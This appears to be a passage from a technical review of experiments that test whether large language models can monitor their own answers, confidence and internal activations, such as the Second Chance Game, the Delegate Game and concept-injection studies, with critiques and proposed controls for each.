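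Ackerman's experiment ran at temperature zero, so the program recorded each model's most probable answer instead of sampling one. Flattening alone would never change that answer, since A still leads B by 42.7 percent to 27.6. To change it, noise would have to alter the ranking, for instance by pushing B above A. This happens most easily when the two are close, so such noise would also tend to favour the second most probable answer. It could do this without raising entropy, since swapping the probabilities of A and B would change the answer but leave the entropy at 1.49 bits.

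The entropy test is therefore better at detecting flattening than at detecting noise that could have changed the recorded answers. The neutral prompt partly controls for this noise because it should also reorder the options, but only if the notice of an error disrupts the model no more than the notice of a lost answer.

### Which models passed

Ackerman applied the tests to 12 models from 2024 and 2025, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (science) and SimpleMC (factual questions). On both sets, eight of the models changed their answers significantly more often in the game than after the neutral prompt. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also passed all three tests on both sets.

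Grok 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off failed only the entropy test, and failed it on both sets. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed the second-favourite test on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with thinking off passed every test on GPQA, but it did not change its answers significantly more often on SimpleMC. Claude Haiku 3 showed no significant increase on either set.

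The effect was small even in the best cases. No model closed more than about half the gap between its neutral change rate and a perfect score, and all of them changed their answers much less often than the 75 percent expected from random choice. The three models that passed everything are all from OpenAI, so they may reflect one approach to training more than three independent successes. Ackerman likewise suggests that post-training plays a part.

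*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, gives figures for the four models whose token probabilities were available at the time.

| Model | Changes to second favourite, GPQA | Changes to second favourite, SimpleMC | Change in entropy, GPQA | Change in entropy, SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
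| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

The second-favourite test does not separate these models. Grok 3 has the highest share on GPQA, while GPT-4o's share there is only just reliably above a third (95 percent interval, 35.2 to 51.7). A fall in entropy distinguishes the two OpenAI models. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash may have added noise or partly avoided their own answers, either of which can raise entropy. Their entropy did not rise in the same way after the neutral prompt, so something about being told to change probably caused the rise.

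### How the interpretation changed

The interim report suggested that every model except GPT-4.1 might be using another strategy to make up for being unable to predict its own answers. GPT-4.1 changed its answers more often, favoured its second choice and became more certain of its new answer. The later paper, which first appeared in September 2025, concludes that several models perform in a way that is difficult to explain without self-modelling.

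The evidence on individual models changed less than this suggests. GPT-4o had already passed the entropy test in the interim data, and Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed it both times. The more favourable reading is largely due to additional models, including GPT-4o mini, and a larger best effect. In the interim report, the best effect was only about a quarter of the maximum.

A model may sometimes predict its answer without using the prediction, which resembles monitoring without control. In the Delegate Game, a test of confidence from the same paper, Grok 3 sometimes volunteered what it would have answered, and on short factual questions this often matched its recorded answer. Yet on the same set of questions, it did not change its answers more often in the Second Chance Game. However, writing out a likely answer is easier than silently predicting it and choosing another, so an experimenter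 who wants to test silent prediction should prevent the model from reasoning in writing before it chooses.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) measures a related ability by asking a model whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer and comparing the reply with what the model does. The Second Chance Game differs in testing whether a model can act on a prediction about itself rather than report it.

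### Models repeated the answers they were surest of

Ackerman found that higher entropy in the first round predicted more changed answers in every model with available probabilities. (The interim report describes this correlation as negative, but its argument makes sense only if it is positive.) A model that predicts its own answers should instead find the confident ones easiest to avoid. It can be almost certain that it chose A before if it gives A a probability of 95 percent, but it might easily misidentify its earlier answer if it gives A 35 percent and B 33. Ackerman takes the positive correlation as a sign that the models simulate themselves differently from humans.

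The pattern has simpler explanations. Noise that reorders the options would also produce it, because a little noise can reverse a close ranking. A model may also discount the notice that its earlier answer was wrong. If its reasoning strongly favors A, it may repeat A despite the notice, and doing so would be right on the questions it had answered correctly. This would lower the change rate even of a model that could predict all of its answers.

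Two additions to Ackerman's design could help. The experimenter could calculate the normalised change rate separately for questions with low and high first-round entropy. If noise were the cause, the increase over the neutral prompt should almost disappear on low-entropy questions, where the model had a clear favourite. They could also ask for a different answer without claiming that the first was wrong, and tell the model that the new answer need not be correct. If confident answers then changed much more often, the models' earlier failure to change them probably came from a tendency to keep confident answers rather than an inability to predict them.

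### Avoiding the obvious answer

None of Ackerman's three tests rules out another explanation. A model told that its answer was wrong may infer that the question is a trick and that the obvious answer is wrong. It would then avoid the answer most solvers would give, without working out what its own answer would have been.

On most questions, the model's favourite answer is also the popular choice. If A is both, removing A for being popular gives exactly the figures in the last column of the worked example. The change rate rises to 100 percent, most changes go to the second favourite, and entropy falls. The neutral prompt can't rule this out, because being told that an answer was lost gives the model no reason to suspect the obvious option.

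A comparison of two prompts adds to the suspicion. The interim report also tested a milder prompt that told the model its answer was incorrect and to choose again, but didn't explicitly demand a different answer. The full prompt raised the change rate above this by only 3.0 points on GPQA and 4.4 on SimpleMC. The report treats the increase as evidence that the models were behaving strategically. But its small size also suggests that much of the effect may come from telling the model it made an error, which is the information a model would need to infer that the obvious answer is wrong.

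### Hidden answers without news of an error

An experiment with a different purpose shows how much it can matter whether an answer is the model's own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice from a fictitious model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out.

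Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5 percent of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1 percent when they were visible, averaged over the three kinds of advice. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blanked out. GPT-4o, given no advice on a harder version of the task, changed 35.2 percent of its hidden answers and 0.7 percent of its visible ones.

So GPT-4o changed about a third of its answers even though it had received no new information and no instruction to avoid any answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute such changes to random sampling and small differences in the prompt. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so the same rate can't be assumed for Ackerman's experiment, but it shows that a hidden-answer test would be misleading without a neutral condition.

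The models also changed their answers more often when their initial confidence had been low, even when the first answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues measured this confidence from the probabilities of the two options, so the models didn't have to report it. The first-round probabilities predict later behaviour, but this isn't evidence of monitoring, because a model that simply answers again will also change more often when the options are nearly tied.

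In a further experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma changed 33.2 percent of visible answers and 31.3 percent of hidden ones, so the effect of seeing the answer disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that seeing an answer makes the model less likely to change it only when the model takes the answer to be its own. But the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have lowered Gemma's confidence in the answer. A cleaner comparison would state in both prompts that the accuracy is unknown and change only which model the answer is attributed to.

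### Controls for the obvious answer

Ackerman's experiment did not include the following proposed controls. The first attributes the hidden error to another solver. The experimenter would tell the model that another solver's answer was incorrect and ask it to choose a different answer from that solver's, keeping everything else unchanged. In a matching neutral prompt, the experimenter would say that the other solver's answer was lost.

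On ordinary questions, this control alone does little to distinguish the two explanations. If another solver got a question wrong, the obvious answer is the best guess at what that solver chose, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge should avoid it. Equal change rates after the model's own errors and another solver's would therefore fit both explanations. A higher rate after the model's own errors would also be ambiguous, because a model might respond more strongly to criticism of itself.

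The second control uses questions on which the model's earlier answer was unusual. An experimenter could give the same questions to several other models and keep the questions on which the tested model chose A while most of the others chose B. A model that avoids its own earlier answer should then avoid A, often choosing B, while a model that avoids the obvious answer, B, has no reason to avoid A.

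Combining the two controls gives clear predictions.

| What the model does | Own error, usual answer | Own error, unusual answer | Another's error, usual answer | Another's error, unusual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts and avoids the relevant answer | Changes | Changes | Changes | Keeps |
| Avoids the obvious answer | Changes | Keeps | Changes | Keeps |
| Adds noise | Sometimes changes | Changes more often | Sometimes changes | Changes more often |

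The questions with unusual answers are the informative ones because a self-modeller should change its answer after its own error and keep it after another solver's error, while the two rivals should respond the same way to both. Noise should cause more changes on these questions, since a model is probably less certain when it disagrees with most others. Each type of question therefore needs its own neutral change rate, and the experimenter should match the usual and unusual answers on their first-round probabilities.

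The tested model may also misjudge which answer other models favour. In a separate conversation, the experimenter could ask it which option most solvers would choose, and keep only the questions on which it names an option other than its own earlier answer. If the model still avoids its earlier answer on those questions more often than it does after the neutral prompt or another solver's error, avoiding the obvious answer would no longer explain the result.

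## Test confidence and opting out against cues in the question

A confidence test is less demanding than the Second Chance Game because the model only has to predict whether its answer would be right, not which answer it would give. But a similar rival explanation applies, because a model that declines to answer questions most solvers would find hard can appear to know its own limits.

### Three things called confidence

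Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. These ratings are often coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which more than 78 percent of ratings on a 0 to 100 scale fell on three round numbers.

Token probabilities give a finer measure. Cacioli averages the logarithm of the probability of each token in an answer, which makes long and short answers easier to compare, but this average partly reflects how fluent the wording is. As Ackerman notes, a model has no direct access to these probabilities while it writes, though an earlier stage of its processing may contain similar information.

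Sample agreement is the share of runs that give the majority-vote winner. If nine of ten runs give the same year for one battle, and no year appears more than three times in ten runs for another, the first answer is more likely to be right. But the experimenter, not the model, compares the runs. Disagreement among different models in an ensemble can also predict errors, even if none of the models can assess its own work. Agreement is evidence of monitoring only if the model's own ratings or decisions vary with it.

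### The Delegate Game

Ackerman's Delegate Game resembles the opt-out tests for monkeys. A model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt includes results from 50 earlier questions, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. A separate baseline test records which questions the model answers correctly on its own and, where token probabilities are available, the entropy of its answers. A model that monitors its confidence should delegate more of the questions it failed or was unsure about.

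The analysis has to allow for cues in the question, as an invented example shows. A model can answer 40 of 50 history questions and 20 of 50 chemistry questions. It delegates 10 percent of the history questions and 50 percent of the chemistry questions, choosing at random within each subject. On average, it delegates 40 percent of the questions it would get wrong and only 23 percent of those it would get right, even though its decisions depend only on the subject.

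Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two variables vary together after removing what other variables explain. The controls included topic, answer type, human difficulty ratings, question length and the share of non-alphabetic characters. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

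Many of the 17 models delegated questions they had failed more often than questions they had answered correctly, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four question sets. With entropy in place of correctness, the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. Entropy is the more sensitive measure because a model can have low entropy on a wrong answer. A model that delegates the questions it is uncertain about is using its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty predicts its errors poorly.

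Cues in the question often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Nearly 30 percent of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they did better than average on them.

The list of controls may be too short, since it would miss a cue such as an obscure name. Controlling for a model's guess about what other people know may also remove too much, because that guess could draw on the model's own confidence.

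Ackerman also tested for response competition, in which a model delegates only because it does not strongly favor any answer. In a second version of the experiment, the model first wrote only whether it would answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained in the models Ackerman selected for this test.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better teammate would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on a set of short factual questions. To do this, a model has to monitor its own knowledge, judge its teammate correctly and be willing to delegate. Some models, especially OpenAI's, answered too many questions themselves even when the teammate was much better.

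### Separating sensitivity from accuracy and bias

In this invented table, each model answers 100 questions and then keeps or withdraws each answer. A decision fits if the model keeps a right answer or withdraws a wrong one.

| Model | Right, kept | Right, withdrawn | Wrong, kept | Wrong, withdrawn | Decisions that fit | Withdrawal gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 0 points | 0 |
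| Cautious | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 76% | 50 points | 1.37 |
| Bold | 57 | 3 | 24 | 16 | 73% | 35 points | 1.39 |

The eager model has the most decisions that fit, but only because it is usually right and usually keeps its answers. It keeps 90 percent of both its right and its wrong answers, so its decisions contain no information about which answers are wrong.

The cautious and bold models differ mainly in their bias towards keeping answers. That is enough to change the withdrawal gap, the measure Cacioli used to rank 20 models, from 50 to 35 points. The last column corrects for bias:

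d′ = z(share of right answers kept) − z(share of wrong answers kept).

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The formula assumes the model's internal evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If the widths differ, the result still depends somewhat on bias. An alternative is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

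Gemini 3 Flash resembled the eager model in a real experiment. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and separately asked whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's replies about whether it knew the answers matched its results 90.7 percent of the time, the highest figure among three commercial models. But it answered 92.7 percent of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by claiming to know every answer. Its d′ was 0.68, the lowest of the three.

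Correcting for bias does not remove the effect of surface cues. The model that delegates by subject has a d′ of about 0.5, even though its decisions to delegate are unrelated to its success within either subject.

Another problem is that a model with better evidence about the answers also has better evidence for judging them. Psychologists use a measure called meta-d′ to allow for this. They first calculate d′, which measures how well someone tells two possible answers apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and the M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the M-ratio is 0.5, so the ratings use only part of the available information. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this approach where possible, but notes that recent work challenges the view that the ratio is independent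 of task performance and bias.

*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models in its DMC framework. A model answers two-option questions and rates its confidence. The researchers estimate its ability from the answers alone, then calculate the ability that an ideal judge of confidence would need to match the ratings. The difference between the two is the model's metacognitive score. This score varied much less than calibration measures. It was also consistent with how well models performed on a separate test of abstaining, which suggests that it wasn't stable merely because it was insensitive.

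Meta-d′ does not suit open questions, which have no pair of alternatives. Cacioli instead calculates how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence scores remove:

information shared by correctness and confidence / entropy of correctness.

On trivia questions, this share ranged from 15 percent in Gemma 2 to 30 percent in the base version of Llama 3. Even meaningless scores produce a slightly positive value in a finite sample, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times and subtracted the average result.

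An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with the four models' ranking on one measure exactly reversed on the other. This was largely due to a faulty scorer that often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. Among answers that people judged correct, it missed 53 percent from one model and 26 percent from another. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and its confidence fell from most informative to third. The inverse relationship weakened on one question set and disappeared on the other. Mistral may have ranked first earlier because longer answers had lower average token probabilities and were also more likely to be rejected. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of the scoring for each model before interpreting a difference in monitoring.

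### Ratings that do not guide effort

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success before solving each of 100 problems and again afterwards. Higher ratings generally went with higher accuracy. But the models did not consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low, and several reasoned for less time.

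Ignoring a low rating can be sensible, depending on the payoffs. In Cacioli's battery, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could ask for a hint before answering but answered directly 98.6 percent of the time. A hint halved the credit, so asking made sense only when the model's chance of success without one was below one half. The model's score of 0.91 suggests that few items were that hard for it.

Cao and colleagues built a program, which they call a metacognitive harness, to act on the ratings of the same model:

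1. The model rates its chance of success without doing any working.
2. It solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier, fitted to the 100 earlier problems, uses both ratings to decide whether to stop or retry.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its working, and has instructions to try a different approach. It makes up to four attempts.
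5. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model picks one without seeing the ratings.

The harness raised accuracy on 1,859 questions from 48.3 percent for a single attempt to 56.9 percent, using an average of 2.4 attempts. Selecting from four independent attempts scored 53.7 percent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the harness also prompted for a different approach and passed on the model's doubts. Some of its advantage could come from strategy diversification.

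A smaller test on 100 questions comes closer to isolating the effect of the ratings. A single attempt scored 44.0 percent, the harness 47.0, and a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, 45.7. Random retries therefore produced more than half of the gain. The remaining 1.3 points are far too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 100 questions. If the two methods disagreed on 10 percent of questions, detecting a real difference of that size with 80 percent probability would take roughly 4,600 questions.

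The ratings were still informative. When the harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent under random stopping. Good stopping decisions can save money without raising accuracy much, because an extra attempt at a question the model has already solved usually does little harm.

A shuffled control would isolate the ratings better. Each question would receive the pair of ratings from another question, while the classifier, the retry instructions and the selection step stayed the same. This keeps the number of attempts about equal. The experimenter should run it in two forms:

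- **Shuffle among all questions.** A drop in accuracy shows that the ratings helped, possibly by identifying difficult subjects.
- **Shuffle among questions of the same subject and difficulty.** A drop here shows that the ratings contained information beyond those cues.

The simplest solution is to leave the reasons for the ratings out of every condition in this test, because a reason from another question would look absurd in a retry prompt.

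### What a model learns when trained to predict its accuracy

Training can make confidence much more accurate, but the model may learn facts about subjects instead of a way to assess itself. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. On subjects held out from training, predictions correlated at 0.73 with the actual probabilities, compared with 0.04 before training. The two figures come from different methods, since the untrained models wrote their estimates and the trained ones produced them through an added output.

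Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options).

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's probability of answering correctly is only 0.01. Questions where the model strongly favours a wrong option therefore distinguish a prediction of accuracy from a prediction of consistency.

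On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (r = 0.94) than with its accuracy (r = 0.81), and it greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered new specialties. In tests by Yax and colleagues on science and medicine, the predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency.

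They interpret this as two kinds of learning. On questions similar to the training questions, a model learns how well it does on particular topics, as an outside observer with its test results could. On less similar questions, it relies on a signal about how settled its own answer is. That signal transfers, but it cannot reveal errors the model makes consistently. To check that the signal comes from inside the model, researchers could train a second model to predict the first one's consistency from the questions alone.

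Park and colleagues trained models differently. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each on its answers and on whether it knew when it was right, and moved the original towards the best-scoring copies. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93. They then tested several simpler explanations:

- **Learning the question format.** A new prompt let models reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The share of replies that fitted the results rose from 59.9 to 78.1 percent in the 3B model and from 60.1 to 66.8 percent in the 7B model.
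- **Shortcuts in one dataset or language.** The improvement carried over to other datasets and to languages besides English.
- **Familiar subject matter.** Before the confidence training, the researchers taught the 1.5B model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events. The confidence training used only real trivia, yet d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

The last control removes familiarity that comes from the original training data but may introduce a new kind. The model got about half of the invented questions right, which suggests that the test included the half it had studied. If so, it could do well by recognising which questions it had seen, without assessing whether it could recall the answers. A stricter version would show the model every question equally often during training but give the answers to only half.

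### Compare the model with an outside predictor

An experimenter can train a separate model on the tested model's record of right and wrong answers, using only the questions as input, instead of hand-picking a list of cues. The separate model then estimates the tested model's chance of success on new questions. If the tested model's decisions help predict its success beyond that estimate, they are evidence of monitoring.

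The comparison is easier to interpret when questions are matched on predicted difficulty. The experimenter pairs a question the model usually gets right with one it usually gets wrong, where the outside predictor gives both the same chance of success. A model that relies on the same cues as the predictor should delegate both equally often. Each question needs several baseline runs, because a model with a 50 percent chance of success can't predict the result of a single run.

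In two studies, models predicted their own performance or behaviour no better than other models did. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict each other's success from the question alone about as well as their own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested predictions of behaviour more generally and found that an outside model did better. When models saw their own measured history, their predictions of their behaviour correlated with the results at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for another model given the same history.

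These ties may hide some self-knowledge, because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from internal activations, taken either from that model or from another one reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations had little or no advantage over the best alternative. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none on mathematics.

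This selection may exaggerate the factual advantage. If the other model knows an answer, its activations may suggest that the question is easy, which is misleading because the selection guarantees that the tested model got it wrong. A fairer comparison would use activations from a third model whose results weren't used to choose the questions. The classifiers also show only that the model contains information about success, so the experimenter would still need to test whether the model's decisions use that information.

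Testing in a new domain helps rule out the possibility that the model is relying on a memorised record of its strong and weak subjects. But some cues, such as obscure names or unusually long questions, predict difficulty in many domains. Researchers should therefore test the outside predictor in the same new domain, with the same training, and check that the model outperforms it there too.

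## Test reports of internal states against the input alone

Some experiments ask a model directly about its internal activations. The model answers only once, so neither extra attempts nor more varied ones can explain a correct answer. The model could still answer correctly because the input gives the answer away, because the experimenter's intervention makes it more likely to say yes, or because it detects that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is in its own activations.

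### Labels computed from a model's own activations

In biofeedback, people watch a live reading of their heart rate or brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method to language models:

1. A model reads sentences in which someone describes doing something moral or immoral.
2. A program averages the model's activations in one layer over each sentence and scores them along a chosen direction, by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. With only two activations, 2 and 1, and a direction of 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
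3. The program labels high scores 1 and low scores 0.
4. The model sees a series of sentences with their labels and has to label a new sentence.

One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction. Among the components, it did better on those that accounted for more of the variation. Its accuracy stayed well below the theoretical maximum for an observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations.

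### What the sentence alone gives away

The activations depend on the sentence, so the sentence may be enough to predict the label. A model that labels sentences correctly along the moral direction may simply be judging whether the behaviour is moral. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this possibility with two controls on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

The relabelling control shuffled the moral and immoral labels before finding the direction that best separated them. The new labels still described the models' activations but no longer corresponded to morality. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

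For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences' embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before any layer processes it. This classifier typically predicted the labels at least as well as the language model did.

They ran a similar check on an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact, such as one presenting Rome as the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the scores into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. The classifier in the check received only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer, here "France" and "Rome".

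| Model and answer | Always the commonest group | Model | Input-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 57% | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 42% | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 57% | 42% | 50% |

Some scores are below the values in the first column because the training examples were spread evenly over the three groups and the test questions were not. The classifier learned from 450 questions, while the model saw only 30 examples, so the comparison shows that the input contains enough information to match the model, but not that the model relied on it.

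The relabelling result is ambiguous too, because the direction found after shuffling may account for little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues found such directions harder to report. A stricter test would use a direction whose labels a classifier can learn from the activations but not from the input alone, given the same number of examples. If the model also learned those labels, it probably would not have done so from the sentence alone.

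Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to write sentences that would produce a given label, and treated success as control over activations. Singh and colleagues reply that this may be ordinary writing to a specification. If a model infers that label 1 goes with moral behaviour, it only has to write about moral behaviour to succeed.

### Privileged access

These controls test for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer cannot recover as well from the input. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) add the condition that the model's method must be more reliable than any method available to a third party for the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model without such access to a patient who wakes up and reads a thermometer that someone else used on them. The patient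 learns their own temperature, but anyone else could learn it the same way.

Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting. They were no better at judging their own setting than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

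The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Felix Binder and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of a reply would be. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same facts about it did. But this advantage may exist only because a model resembles itself more closely than another model does.

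Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this resemblance in 21 open models that had no training in self-prediction. For each pair of sentences, they measured a model's preference directly:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They then asked the model which sentence was more acceptable and compared its answers with its own preferences and those of other models. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.20 with its own preferences and at 0.10 with an unrelated model's. This difference is not evidence of self-knowledge if the answers also correlate at 0.20 with the preferences of a near-twin, trained in the same way from a different random start. In the actual results, more similar models predicted each other better, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The correlations never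 exceeded 0.25, so there was little self-knowledge to find in any case. A second experiment, on word prediction, also showed no advantage for self-prediction beyond model similarity.

Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, which may explain the different results. Their positive result still does not show that a model examined its own states, because the model could have predicted its answer by processing the hypothetical question as if it were real.

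Singh and colleagues also define privileged access mathematically, requiring the labels to share little information with the text but much with the activations. No biofeedback experiment can meet this condition if it is read literally, because for a given model the text completely determines the activations and therefore the labels. The definition is workable only if it refers to what an observer without the model's weights could predict from the text. An experimenter can avoid the problem by changing the activations while keeping the text the same.

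### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models:

1. Record the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a concept vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and that some trials are controls.
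3. Add the concept vector to the activations in one layer while the model answers.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, and then named the concept. The order mattered because a model could otherwise have written the word under the vector's influence and then inferred the injection from its own text.

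Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. The standard versions of the models reported no injections in 100 control trials. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Detection was about as common (18 percent) when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept without claiming an injection. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

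In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had intended the word. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect, so the answer depended on the earlier activations. But the vector may simply have made "bread" seem a more natural reply.

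### Interference or oddity

A model could pass the injection test by detecting that something is unusual, whether in its activations or in its input. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

When the only answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B behaved much like Claude. They rarely reported an injection in control trials and detected some real injections. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. Neither answer was correct for those trials, so the more important test added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. In that test, neither model could reliably tell injections from prompt manipulations. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

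A general detector of oddity could produce this result, but so could other causes. The altered prompts were visible, so a model that fails to identify them may have misunderstood the task. An experimenter could check this by asking about prompt manipulation alone.

The depth of the injection may also matter. Injections at layer 2 gave the best results for Llama 3.1 70B in a search that extended to layer 79, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. A change at layer 2 may affect the later layers in much the same way as different input text would. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models because their activations are not available outside Anthropic.

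Experiments from later in 2026 support parts of both interpretations. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model for the position, since a tendency to say yes cannot help a model choose among ten positions.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
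|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10 percent of the time. These figures overstate how well the models detect concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the result.

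Accuracy was also low when the concept word appeared in the text and nothing was injected, which counts against an explanation based on the word alone. This is a weaker test of the oddity explanation, since one more word in a list may not look odd. Zou and colleagues also dispute that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They count it as introspection if the report depends on an internal change, that influence is internal, and the model does more than translate the change directly into an answer.

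Models have more trouble identifying the source of a concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) tested six models that accept images. Each had to state what it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was. In 34.7 percent of trials with a plain gray image, Gemma 3 27B detected and named the injected concept without reporting it as visible. It gave only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

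Gemma wrote the exact word in 31.3 percent of trials when the prompt asked about injected thoughts, but in 3.3 percent when the same injection was paired with a prompt asking for the first word that came to mind. The vector's general tendency to make the model write the word therefore does not explain the result. None of the other five models showed this advantage.

Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7 to 2.7 percent when the image showed an unrelated object. When the injection strength was doubled on a gray image, the model reported the concept as visible in 51 percent of trials. With a reworded prompt, it reported injected thoughts, such as "temptation" for an apple, for 93 percent of ordinary images. A low false-alarm rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell an injected concept from its own associations with the input.

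### The circuit behind detection

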